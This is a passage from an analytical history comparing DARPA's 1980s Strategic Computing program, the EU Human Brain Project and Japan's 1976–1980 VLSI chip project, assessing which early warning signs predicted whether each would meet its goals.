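In the May 1985 demonstration, at a test site near Denver, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. It drove 870 of those metres (86 percent) under visual control, above the required 75 percent. In November it passed a harder test, which included a sharp curve and a turn at a junction, with no stored data to rely on, though it sometimes behaved erratically.

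The software was much more fragile than these results suggest. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road all confused it, as did the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the surface. Maryland's researchers wrote four road-following programs, and none worked in all conditions.

| Program | Method or improvement | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanishing point | Worked in the laboratory | On a real road, sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself |
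| Flat earth | Treated the road as perfectly flat, which made it fast | Inaccurate, and worked only on flat ground |
| Hill and dale | Represented the road in three dimensions | Failed on curves |
| Zero bank | Handled the curves | Ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers |

DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a test bed for outside researchers' risky ideas, but preparing for demonstrations took up most of its time. Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. The company's computers did not use Unix, the standard operating system in universities, and it had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network, so outsiders could not easily send it their software. Its engineers had little reason to help them, because an experiment could fail in front of the press and might contribute nothing to the next demonstration. Chuck Thorpe, a robotics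 researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

The demonstrations went well partly because Martin Marietta prioritized them over research. By the end of February 1987, when the first third of the program ended, the vehicle had passed its three main demonstrations, and the latest had gone so well that Kelly held another for reporters. Roland and Shiman mention that the schedule slipped in 1986 but describe no demonstration that came late or failed. An outsider watching the milestones would have seen no cause for alarm, so this sign counts as a missed warning. The contract dates were more informative than the demonstration dates because they showed that the vehicle was running ahead of the research it was supposed to use.

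The trouble became plain in November 1987, when a review panel visited the site the day after the vehicle's yearly demonstration. The vehicle had averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins, but one panel member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, criticized the program as "too much demo-driven". The vehicle was still far from the goal of crossing 50 km of open country at 60 km/h when DARPA quietly dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled it in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

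### Vision, expert systems and speech

Even with more time for experiments, the vehicle might not have succeeded, because nobody knew how to build the general vision system DARPA wanted. Researchers hoped to store descriptions of objects, such as trees and boulders, and have the computer match camera images against them. But a camera supplies only a grid of brightness values, and the computer has to work out which values belong to a tree before it can compare the tree with a stored description. This is difficult because the same tree produces very different values in shade, in glare or half hidden behind a rock.

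DARPA had been funding research on this problem since the mid-1970s, in a program planned to last five years but still running in 1994. In 1991, Carnegie Mellon researchers again concluded that no single system could handle every kind of road, let alone open country.

General-purpose expert systems had a similar gap. An expert system's inference engine applies its rules. Companies had begun to sell the engine without rules, as a "shell", and DARPA hoped that one sufficiently general shell would suit many military tasks.

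It was difficult to build one product for every application because different tasks need different kinds of reasoning. A program diagnosing a stuck fuel valve works back from the symptom to possible causes, while one planning a mission works forward from the present position and compares alternatives. Developers tried to combine all the known methods, but never produced a version that the applications could use. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who took over Kahn's office in 1985, believed that there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving" and favoured systems for particular tasks.

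Speech recognition went much better. A May 1983 draft of the plan set targets of 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a noisy place such as a cockpit. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and by 1987 it had one that recognised 1,000.

Accounts of the 1987 speech recognition system differ. Roland and Shiman give its accuracy as 95 percent and its speed as "10 times real time", which normally means ten seconds of computing for each second of speech. Good Science Project says it kept pace with the speaker at over 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman judge that speech recognition met its numerical goals, partly because it could run on the faster machines DARPA was paying for.

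Speech researchers could draw on linguistics for ideas about how language is structured, and they could tell whether a change had helped by counting the words a program got wrong. Once a method worked on a small vocabulary, a faster computer let them extend it to a larger one. Vision researchers had no general method to extend, so extra speed helped them much less.

Experts had warned about the gap well before the cutoff. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a generally favourable study of military uses for the new computers, but two members of its panel dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped create SAGE, both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA suggested. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable".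 Together with the article by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman that Computers and People reprinted, their dissent is strong evidence of a theory gap within the program's first third.

Other informed readers were more hopeful. Stefik (1985), in *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, called the program "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". *Communications of the ACM* published this assessment in July 1985, five months after publishing the article by Ornstein and colleagues. Stefik was right about the overscheduling, which was already distorting work on the land vehicle, but he did not see it as a reason to doubt the program as a whole.

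### How far the armed services committed themselves

The navy was the most willing customer. It set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version of the software and told the developers what to change. An expert system called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped to assign them, arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. But FRESH was only one of five expert systems planned for the headquarters, and work on the second began in August 1987, nearly a year late.

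Another navy system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so the navy removed all secret data before sending the software back to them for improvement. The developers had to guess what information the system would handle and test it with invented data. The navy found the system useful, although it could not keep up with events in real time.

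The air force also committed itself to the Pilot's Associate, and its laboratory at Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning and supervised the work. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to pay half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised on evasive action. But it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Good Science Project notes that this was not behind schedule, because the planners were counting on faster computers. If speeds doubled every 18 months, hardware alone would make the system six times faster in about four years. The air force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years, but the project ended around 1991 without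 producing one.

The army showed little interest in the land vehicle because it had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. One officer, apparently unaware that the vehicle was only an experiment, complained that it was too easy a target because it was huge, slow and white. But in 1985 the army agreed to share the cost of a different application, a planning system for land battles.

The program as a whole had committed users by February 1987, so the sign "no committed user" also failed to give warning. The sign was more useful for judging individual applications. The vehicle had no committed user, and DARPA cancelled it first. The navy worked closely with the developers and got a tool it used every day. The Pilot's Associate was the exception, because it never entered service despite having an enthusiastic customer and companies that invested their own money.

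### The founders leave

The program lost its founders within six months. Conway left in March 1985, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. None left in public protest. Cooper had said from the start that he would stay exactly four years, and Kahn had been planning for some time to set up his own research organisation.

They left behind a divided program. Kahn and Conway had spent the first half of 1984 competing for control of it, and Cooper responded by creating a separate office for applications and moving Conway into it. Kahn's office kept most of the research, but three other offices ran four of the five applications programs, which made it harder to coordinate the applications with the research they depended on. From February 1985 until June 1986, the program had no office or head of its own.

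Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, drafted a plan in the summer of 1985 to combine the contractors' work. For each AI function, one contractor would assemble a complete working system from the other contractors' parts, test it away from the pressure of demonstrations, and pass a new version to the applications about every two years. Kahn left before adopting the plan, and DARPA never formally adopted it, although the remaining managers followed some of its principles. According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA tried at least eight times during the program to impose a management scheme.

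Kahn's departure counts as an early sign in the expert departure category because he was a specialist who best understood how the parts should fit together, and much of that understanding was unwritten. The sign is weaker at DARPA than elsewhere because its managers normally stay only a few years, and no other director had served as long as Cooper, who stayed four. The protest by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility strengthens the sign slightly, but most computer scientists welcomed the program and its money.

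The lack of independent review is a clearer sign. DARPA chose the projects, judged their results and decided which to continue. An advisory committee that met twice a year from 1986 included outsiders, but DARPA's director appointed them. DARPA also funded the Defense Science Board study, which looked independent, and Ohlander was the study's executive secretary. The study did, however, print the dissent by Brooks and Everett.

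Congress also controlled the total budget, which was a cruder check. DARPA received about $220 million of the $295 million budgeted for fiscal years 1984 to 1986, partly because of a new law to reduce the federal deficit. That was a little over a fifth of the eventual $1 billion, so most of the money was still unspent a third of the way through the program. During 1986, the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, and Carnegie Mellon, which had hoped for up to five research vehicles, got one.

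These cuts certainly delayed the parallel machines and their software, and some insiders blame the cuts for the program's failure to achieve more. But lack of money cannot explain the main technical failure. The road-following programs were already struggling in 1985, before the worst of the cuts, and Carnegie Mellon still had no general vision system after working on the problem until 1991.

### From machine intelligence to faster computers

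Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, replaced Amarel in the autumn of 1987 and thought DARPA was pursuing AI too early. He argued that an agency with a small budget should wait for the right opportunity, as a surfer waits for a wave, rather than struggle towards a distant goal. He saw such an opportunity in parallel computing but not in AI, and compared pursuing AI with existing ideas to trying to row to the moon. His office's combined budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

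Thinking Machines had benefited from the interest in parallel computing even before Schwartz arrived. With DARPA's support, the company built the Connection Machine, which divided a problem among about 65,000 simple processors. DARPA had backed the design for AI, but it also proved well suited to scientific arithmetic. A second model, introduced in April 1987, had improved processors for such work, and by 1988 it could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion arithmetic operations per second on large problems. DARPA arranged for at least 16 of these machines to go to various organisations. The machines were a considerable advance in computing, but researchers still lacked a theory of vision or common sense.

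About a month after Schwartz took over, Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, proposed a new initiative to reach a trillion operations per second. DARPA's 1989 plan for a second phase still placed machine intelligence at the top of the pyramid. High Performance Computing, the federal program that absorbed the work after about 1990, replaced machine intelligence with scientific "grand challenges."

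The replacement of this target came too late to be an early sign. But Schwartz began changing priorities less than a year after the cutoff, so an outsider who waited a little longer would have seen the change begin.

The program's first third also gave no sign that its hardware would be overtaken. DARPA's parallel computers were only just entering use by February 1987, so nobody could compare two sets of benchmarks and see the machines' lead shrink. Brooks came closest to foreseeing the problem in 1984, when he advised DARPA to promote powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. By 1995 Carnegie Mellon had a self-steering Honda Accord that ran on an ordinary commercial notebook computer.

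### Useful products and the missing connection

One of the program's most useful services was MOSIS, which made small batches of chips for researchers. Strategic Computing expanded MOSIS but did not create it, since Kahn had approved it in 1979. It grew out of a course that Conway taught at MIT, where standard design rules let students lay out a chip without knowing the details of a particular factory. The students sent their designs over a network to be manufactured and had the chips back within weeks. By 1987 MOSIS was supplying chips with features as small as 1.2 micrometres. It did not depend on any advance in AI, so it was useful whether or not the rest of the pyramid worked.

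The navy's planning tools and DART, the Gulf War logistics program, drew more directly on AI, but each dealt with one well-defined kind of problem. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees.

Roland and Shiman blame the larger failure on a lack of connection. They mean that the researchers and companies never worked to a common plan, that the components did not fit together, and that much of the work never reached a user. The land vehicle supports their view, because better coordination would at least have started the vision research before the vehicle. Gwern instead blames the difficulty of the technology.

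Speech recognition is the best test of these two explanations, and it supports the second. Speech researchers went through the same changes of management as everyone else, yet their work reached the Pilot's Associate because they had something that worked. Carnegie Mellon's experience with vision also supports the second explanation. DARPA had asked it to combine other laboratories' vision software into one system. It made a sincere attempt, but found that parts designed in a laboratory were hard to combine and performed badly outdoors, and it eventually wrote its own software.

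## The European Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023

The Human Brain Project grew out of neuroscientist Henry Markram's ambition to simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer. Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), proposed this in a 2009 TED talk. The simulation would have to model 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, as Stefan Theil recounts in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015). Markram also suggested that such a model would help find drugs, replace some animal experiments and explain disorders such as Alzheimer's disease.

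The proposal sent to the European Union was more careful. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes its aim, which was to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". That aim had no deadline, but Markram kept saying that the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade, and most people judged it by that promise.

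### A competition for billion-euro projects

The European Commission began planning a competition for "flagship" research projects in 2009, partly because its officials feared Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing. It called for proposals in July 2010. In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts chose two of the six finalists, the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon that industry hoped to use in electronics. According to Theil, the jury included at least one neuroscientist, but the others came from other fields. The Commission never published the jurors' names, arguing that secrecy protected them from repercussions.

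The competition's large prizes encouraged applicants to make ambitious promises. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Theil that people in meetings would ask for the plans to sound more exciting, and that soon even the scientists were repeating the exaggerations. The graphene project won the same competition, judged by the same jury, but caused little controversy. Its researchers wanted to find uses for a material that already existed, and the leaders of all its subprojects sat on its executive board.

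The EU was to provide only part of the €1 billion headline budget. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explained that the Commission would put about €430 million into the core project. Researchers who wanted to join as partners had to raise roughly half of the total from national governments and other funders. The project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Miryam Naddaf's 2023 article for Nature, reprinted in Scientific American as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The EU came fairly close to paying its share. Most of the shortfall was in money from partners, who brought in about €200 million.

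An outside observer could have seen the shortfall in partner funding coming. Funding agencies in 24 countries had set up a joint scheme to support the two flagships in November 2013, but Frégnac and Laurent called the partners' half of the budget "entirely hypothetical". Two years after the launch, Theil found that few EU member states had committed anything. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies' reluctance was one of three financial pressures on the project. The partners were outsiders who were supposed to use the project's tools and pay for their own work, so their absence counts as the sign "no committed user", though only a partial one because of the joint scheme. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) still listed new projects with external scientific users as an aim for the final three years.

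### Too few measurements to build a brain

A cell-by-cell simulation requires data on each neuron's shape and electrical behaviour, which other neurons it connects to, and how strong each connection is. Even with only one number per synapse, simulating a human brain would require 100 trillion numbers. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in September 2014 that neuroscientists had no detailed connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, to guide such a simulation. Laboratories also had no common format for the data they had collected.

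Modellers can fill in the missing numbers by guesswork and still get plausible behaviour. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its response is found by multiplying each input by the strength of that input's synapse and adding the results. An experimenter sets both inputs to 1 and measures a response of 10. Strengths of 5 and 5 fit this result, but so do 9 and 1, or 2 and 8. If the experimenter doubles the first input and switches off the second, the three pairs of strengths predict responses of 10, 18 and 4.

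In this example a second measurement is enough to find the answer, because there are only two unknowns. With trillions of unknowns and far fewer measurements, a huge number of models will match every experiment anyone has done but predict different results for the next one. If a model's prediction is wrong, its builders cannot tell which of the guessed numbers caused the error, and the wiring may still be wrong even if the prediction is right.

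Markram answered that neurons follow rules. If cells of a given type always have similar shapes and connect in similar ways, researchers can measure a sample and use an algorithm to fill in the rest. They then compare the simulation with real tissue, and any mismatch shows where they need more data. Pipa and colleagues describe this as the original plan for the project's simulation work, starting with the mouse and moving on to humans. The method is reasonable for a small piece of animal brain, where experimenters can go back and measure what is missing, but much less convincing for a living human brain, where they can repeat few of those experiments.

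Neuroscientists also disagreed about what the finished model should do. Frégnac and Laurent complained that nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for it to test. Others told Theil that copying a brain in such detail would explain no more about memory or emotion than copying a computer atom by atom would explain its software. The project therefore had both kinds of theory gap, because nobody had the measurements and nobody could specify what would count as a correct simulation. Critics had published both objections within a year of the October 2013 launch, more than two years before the first third of the ten-year project ended in January 2017.

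### A grain of rat cortex

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005 to simulate part of a rat's brain, and it became the simulation core of the Human Brain Project. The best evidence for his method came out in October 2015. *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* described a digital model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, about the size of a grain of sand, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

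The researchers first sorted real neurons into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour, so each type represented about 150 of the model's cells on average. An algorithm placed digital neurons in the virtual tissue and found where their branches came close enough to touch. It then kept only as many contacts as biologists had found in real tissue. This left about 8 million connected pairs of neurons, less than 1 percent of the roughly 960 million possible pairs. These connections were the algorithm's estimate of a typical circuit, and nobody had traced them in a rat.

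The simulated tissue reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals without being tuned to fit them. This partly answers the objection about guessed numbers, because a model with badly wrong rules would probably have failed some of these tests. Markram called the work "proof of concept" that researchers could map a piece of brain very accurately (Zusi, *Digital Rat Brain*).

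Critics doubted that the model's detail revealed anything new compared with simpler, more abstract simulations, according to Popular Science's *This Simulated Rat Brain Is Amazing, But Won’t Solve Brain’s Mysteries*. The model also left out blood vessels and all cells other than neurons. Matching known experiments showed that the method could produce realistic electrical activity, but not that it could explain how a brain perceives or remembers.

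The gap in scale was just as large. The table compares the human brain with the rat models and with a map the project's researchers later made of CA1, a part of the hippocampus important for memory.

| Model or map | Neurons | Number needed to equal a human brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rat cortex, 2015 | About 31,000 | 2.8 million |
| Enlarged rat cortex | 211,712 | 406,000 |
| Hippocampal region CA1 | About 5 million | 17,000 |

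Blue Brain had taken ten years to reach 31,000 neurons. To reach 86 billion by the autumn of 2023, the model would have had to double in size about 21 times in eight years, or once every four and a half months. Anyone could have done this calculation in October 2015, well before the end of the project's first third.

More computing power alone would not have closed the gap. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a later study, used the enlarged rat model, but the neurons still lacked most of their synapses because these come from parts of the brain outside the model. The researchers replaced the missing signals with random noise. Markram's group was still publishing on the enlarged model in January 2026, when Isbister, Ecker and colleagues described its electrical behaviour in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*.

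### The neuroscientists revolt

By the time the rat model appeared, Markram had lost control of the Human Brain Project. A dispute began in April 2014, six months after the launch, when his three-person executive committee announced its plans for the larger second phase. The committee proposed to cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, from the core program. It also ended research on non-human primates and limited experiments mainly to brain imaging and atlases. The 18 principal investigators in cognitive neuroscience resigned, including their director. Markram later said the dispute was about how to divide the money.

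On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow, and that others had left since. They asked for a transparent review of the project's science and management. If that failed, they wanted the Commission to give the money to individual researchers instead. They promised not to apply for partner projects if the Commission ignored their recommendations.

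The letter had 156 signatures when its organisers sent it. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* counted 517 within days, and the total eventually passed 800. The early signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn for their work on how the brain keeps track of location.

The Human Brain Project is the clearest case of expert departure among the six projects. Within ten months of the launch, specialists had refused to join, walked out and protested in public. The simulations needed these specialists' data, and Frégnac and Laurent warned that the boycott could leave the project's planned databases empty.

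The signatories had a stake in the outcome, since many of them competed for the same European research money and they were asking the Commission to redirect it to the kind of grant they preferred. Markram told Science|Business that every big science project had faced a rebellion, and his supporters pointed to the Human Genome Project, which biologists had criticized before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technological problems. Their reply is persuasive, because the gap in theory that made brain simulation difficult also made it a poor comparison to the genome project. But the genome project shows that protest alone is weak evidence that a project will fail.

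### Who decided, who was paid and who judged

In September 2014 the project's board of directors started a mediation process under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. Jülich was closely involved in the project, and one of its neuroscientists, Katrin Amunts, became the project's scientific director in 2016. With these ties, the committee had little reason to exaggerate the project's faults, yet all except two of its members agreed with the critics on almost every point.

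The board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The mediators' report was not yet public. A 22-member governing board took over the committee's decisions.

In early March the Commission published a technical review by its own panel, whose members it kept secret. The reviewers saw decent progress in some subprojects but demanded "important corrective actions", as Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* (2015) reports. They told the project's leaders to avoid creating unrealistic expectations "at all costs" and wrote that its parts were still far from forming a single project. In a presentation to funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) described the review as positive.

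The mediators published their 53-page report later in March and were more explicit about conflicts of interest. They found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was shared among 112 institutions. The board's decisions gave money to projects run by Markram and several other board members. Markram also sat on every advisory board, even though these boards assessed the work and he reported to them.

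That fits the sign "no independent review" closely, though not perfectly, because the Commission still reviewed the project and signed its funding agreements. In practice the Commission was a weak check. Theil reports that it began to mention governance problems only after the open letter. The project's own advisory boards had been more alert, and their proposals were public by July 2014. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reported that they wanted the research board to elect a chair who did not lead a subproject, to prevent a conflict of interest.

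The mediators also called the project "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole human brain and about the likely health benefits, but they fully supported its work on data and software, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). They recommended fewer activities, a single set of goals that the project could reach in the time available, and the return of cognitive neuroscience. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that they wanted the directors to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined problems.

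### From simulated brain to shared tools

The project adopted most of this advice. Its new agreement with the Commission in late 2015 restored cognitive neuroscience to the core program and added four research projects, according to Science|Business' *€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years.

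In March 2016, when its planned two-and-a-half-year starting phase was due to end, the project opened six online platforms to outside researchers for work such as brain simulation, high-performance computing and robotics. It therefore met the most visible deadline of its first third. Watching for slipped milestones would have given no warning here, because launching online platforms on time is much easier than simulating a brain.

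The platforms were largely separate at first. From 2019 the project combined them into EBRAINS, a collection of data, software and computing services for brain research. Integrating them became the main work of the last phase, from 2020 to 2023, for which the Commission provided €150 million.

A researcher can use EBRAINS to look up a region in a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, made from slices 20 micrometres thick. The atlas links to data on the region's cells and connections. The researcher can load these data into simulation software and run the simulation on one of several European supercomputers. By September 2023 EBRAINS had about 8,500 users from around 1,500 institutions. Pipa and colleagues caution that this count doesn't separate regular users from people who logged in once.

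One of the simulation programs, The Virtual Brain, produced the project's most promising medical work. It is much simpler than the kind of simulation that made the project famous. It treats a large group of neurons as one unit and calculates the group's average activity, so it needs far fewer numbers than a model of every cell. Doctors can fit it to an epilepsy patient's scans to estimate where seizures begin, which may help a surgeon decide what to remove. A French trial of the method began in 2019 and recruited 356 people, but its results were not yet available when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024.

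Defenders can fairly argue that EBRAINS did not change the project's goal, since the original proposal had promised a computing infrastructure. Pipa and colleagues take this view and count EBRAINS as one of the primary goals the project achieved. Markram said in March 2015 that the reforms would bring the project closer to a permanent research infrastructure, "a CERN for the brain".

But the infrastructure was originally a means of emulating the brain, and in 2015 the project's leaders stopped aiming to deliver a whole simulated brain by 2023, though they kept the project's name and funding. This meets the definition of a replaced target, and it happened early enough to count as a warning sign. DARPA's Strategic Computing program, by comparison, dropped its goal of machine intelligence only after the first third of the program had ended.

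Some critics disliked the infrastructure even before it became the main product. Frégnac and Laurent complained in 2014 that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in database management. Yet without the change, the project would probably have spent eight more years on a simulation that it could neither complete nor check. Replacing a target can therefore be good for taxpayers and still be a reliable sign that a project will miss its original goal.

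The project's special-purpose hardware gave no early warning. The project supported two neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, because ordinary supercomputers were too slow for studying learning. Pipa and colleagues write that a supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At five minutes per second, simulating a day of learning would take 300 days. One of the neuromorphic machines, SpiNNaker, was the first to run a standard model of a small cortical circuit in real time, in about 2020. Groups using supercomputers and graphics chips then matched that speed with newer technology, but by that time the project's first third was long over.

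### The Commission's experts and the critics

The Commission published its ten-year assessment of the project in September 2024. The directorate that had created the flagship competition appointed the five experts who wrote the assessment, Pipa and colleagues. None of them ran the project, but they had taken part in its periodic reviews, so they were partly judging work they had helped steer. Commission officials assisted them, and the people they interviewed, including Amunts, were part of the project.

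The experts judged the project very favourably, crediting it with a "transformative impact" on brain research, more than 3,000 publications, 12 new companies and a leading atlas of the human brain. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. EBRAINS announced the assessment in *Independent expert report*, which quotes only the praise.

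The chapters on individual fields are less flattering. The experts found the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented, with little direct effect on the applications in the original proposal. Robotics researchers had only partly connected their work with the brain models. The project had worked on a platform for sharing hospital data since its early years, but few people used it. These criticisms are more informative than the general praise because the panel was inclined to be generous.

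Naddaf's article for Nature a year earlier was independent of the Commission, and several scientists she interviewed made similar complaints. Frégnac, who was by then a member of the project, said that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who had left it, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and found none. David Hansel, who never joined, thought the project had failed to choose a list of reasonable questions. Wolf and Hansel had signed the open letter, and Frégnac had co-written the 2014 critique, so they were not neutral either. John Ngai, who directs the large American brain research program, was more positive. He defended collecting data without a grand hypothesis and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

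The disagreement is mainly about by-products. Naddaf states that the project did not simulate the whole human brain, and the Commission's experts do not claim that it did. They write that connecting the microscopic parts of the brain to behaviour "is still in its early phase". The project failed to meet its stated goal but did well in producing useful by-products, particularly the atlas. However, nobody has shown that ordinary research grants would have produced less for €607 million.

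EBRAINS nearly ran out of money as soon as the project ended. In March 2023 the Commission rejected its application for €38 million. After negotiating with the project, the Commission reopened the call in June and later awarded the full amount to a successor, EBRAINS 2.0, which runs from January 2024 until 2026. Pipa and colleagues reported more than 10,000 users by 2024, but warned that EBRAINS would need more public support to expand and would have to become easier to use before private customers would pay for it.

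## Japan's VLSI chip project, 1976 to 1980

Six years before the Fifth Generation project began, MITI brought together five of its future members to learn how to manufacture much denser chips. In March 1976 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba formed the VLSI Technology Research Association for four years. VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means putting a great many circuits on one chip. Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983) writes in *From Imitation to Innovation* that MITI organised its later projects, including the Fifth Generation, on the model of this one. The two projects had similar joint laboratories but very different goals.

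The VLSI project cost about ¥70 billion, or $288 million at the time. The government provided about ¥30 billion of this, or 43 percent, in interest-free loans. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, also gives ¥30 billion, but the National Academies' chapter *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the public share at 60 percent. The companies had to repay the loans if they profited from the technology, so taxpayers risked less than the ¥30 billion suggests.

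### Finer lines on silicon

The project began as a response to fears about IBM's memory chips. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 1990) reports that a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM in 1975 and saw what he thought was a million-bit memory chip. Japanese manufacturers expected IBM to use such chips in a new line of computers by 1980, but they had only recently developed a 4,000-bit chip themselves. Each generation of chips held four times as many bits as the last and took about three years to develop. Okuyama, an engineer who has written a history of the industry, estimates that at that pace the manufacturers would not have reached a million bits until 1988.

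To print a circuit, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask. Chemicals then wash away part of the film and etch the material underneath. In the mid-1970s Japanese companies were developing chips with lines 3 to 5 micrometres wide. Narrowing the lines to 1 micrometre would fit 9 to 25 times as many circuit elements into the same area. A million-bit chip needed about 64 times as many memory cells as a 16,000-bit one, so engineers also had to make the chips larger and the cells more compact.

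The association thought light would be too coarse to draw lines narrower than a micrometre, so it put most of its hopes in electron-beam lithography, in which a machine draws the pattern by steering a narrow beam of electrons across the film. The method produces very fine lines but is slow.

The association also paid for better optical equipment. Existing machines exposed the whole wafer at once through a full-size mask, which became harder as wafers grew and circuit lines shrank. A newer machine, later called a stepper, projects one chip's pattern through a reducing lens, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure for the next chip.

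All these methods extended something that already worked. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, had helped build an electron-beam machine in 1967 and made a prototype transistor with a 1-micrometre-long channel in 1969 (Shimura, 2016, *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*). Nikon built its first stepper from lenses it already sold to the printing industry and mechanisms from its measuring machines, according to Shoichiro Yoshida, who was in charge of the prototype (SEMI, *Oral History Interview Shoichiro Yoshida*).

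Many engineers still doubted that the project would succeed, because it needed new instruments and a better understanding of silicon. These obstacles were serious, but they were not a theory gap, because engineers could measure whether a line was 1 micrometre wide. The Fifth Generation's machines would need common sense, which nobody knew how to specify.

### Rivals in one laboratory

The five companies didn't want a joint laboratory. According to Kiyonori Sakakibara, the idea came from the governing Liberal Democratic Party, and even MITI was sceptical. The companies joined to get the subsidies. The project spent an average of ¥17.5 billion a year, two or three times what they could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. They were also in financial trouble and feared IBM more than each other, according to Scott Callon, whose book on MITI's projects was reviewed in MIT Technology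 Review (*Questioning Japan's Miracle*, 1997).

About 100 researchers worked in the association's joint laboratory, in a wing leased from NEC. Tarui limited them to "fundamental and common" problems, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Three of the six teams worked on drawing finer lines, one on silicon crystals, one on processing, and one on testing and devices. The laboratory left out design work that was close to a finished product.

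Most of the project's research took place elsewhere, in two groups of companies. One group was Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, and the other was NEC and Toshiba. Staff worked mainly at their own companies, developing chips for sale, so the companies did not have to reveal their most valuable knowledge to rivals.

Even the limited sharing took a long time to arrange. The companies argued for about half a year over where to put the joint laboratory, and for about a year over what it should study. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, said the discussions "looked like a quarrel".

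Tarui chose the researchers by name and asked the companies to lend them. Each team included people from several companies, and some problems, such as warped wafers, involved all six teams. The companies kept evaluating their own staff, which reassured them that they still had a place to return to. Nebashi spent many evenings drinking with the researchers and listening to their complaints, which one participant called "management by whisky".

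Each company also had a factory ready to use the results. Okuyama's *半導体の歴史* ("History of Semiconductors", 2012) describes how this worked at Hitachi. In December 1975 the company set up a development centre at its Musashi chip factory for its part of the project. Hitachi's central laboratory studied new techniques, the centre turned them into a chip a factory could make, and the semiconductor division manufactured and sold it. Engineers who had just finished the 16,000-bit chip moved to the centre to work on the next one.

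Hitachi needed the memory for its own large computers as well as for sale. The participants were therefore also the project's users, and they put about ¥40 billion of their own money into it. Manufacturers refused to put their own money into the Fifth Generation.

### Patents, machines and market share

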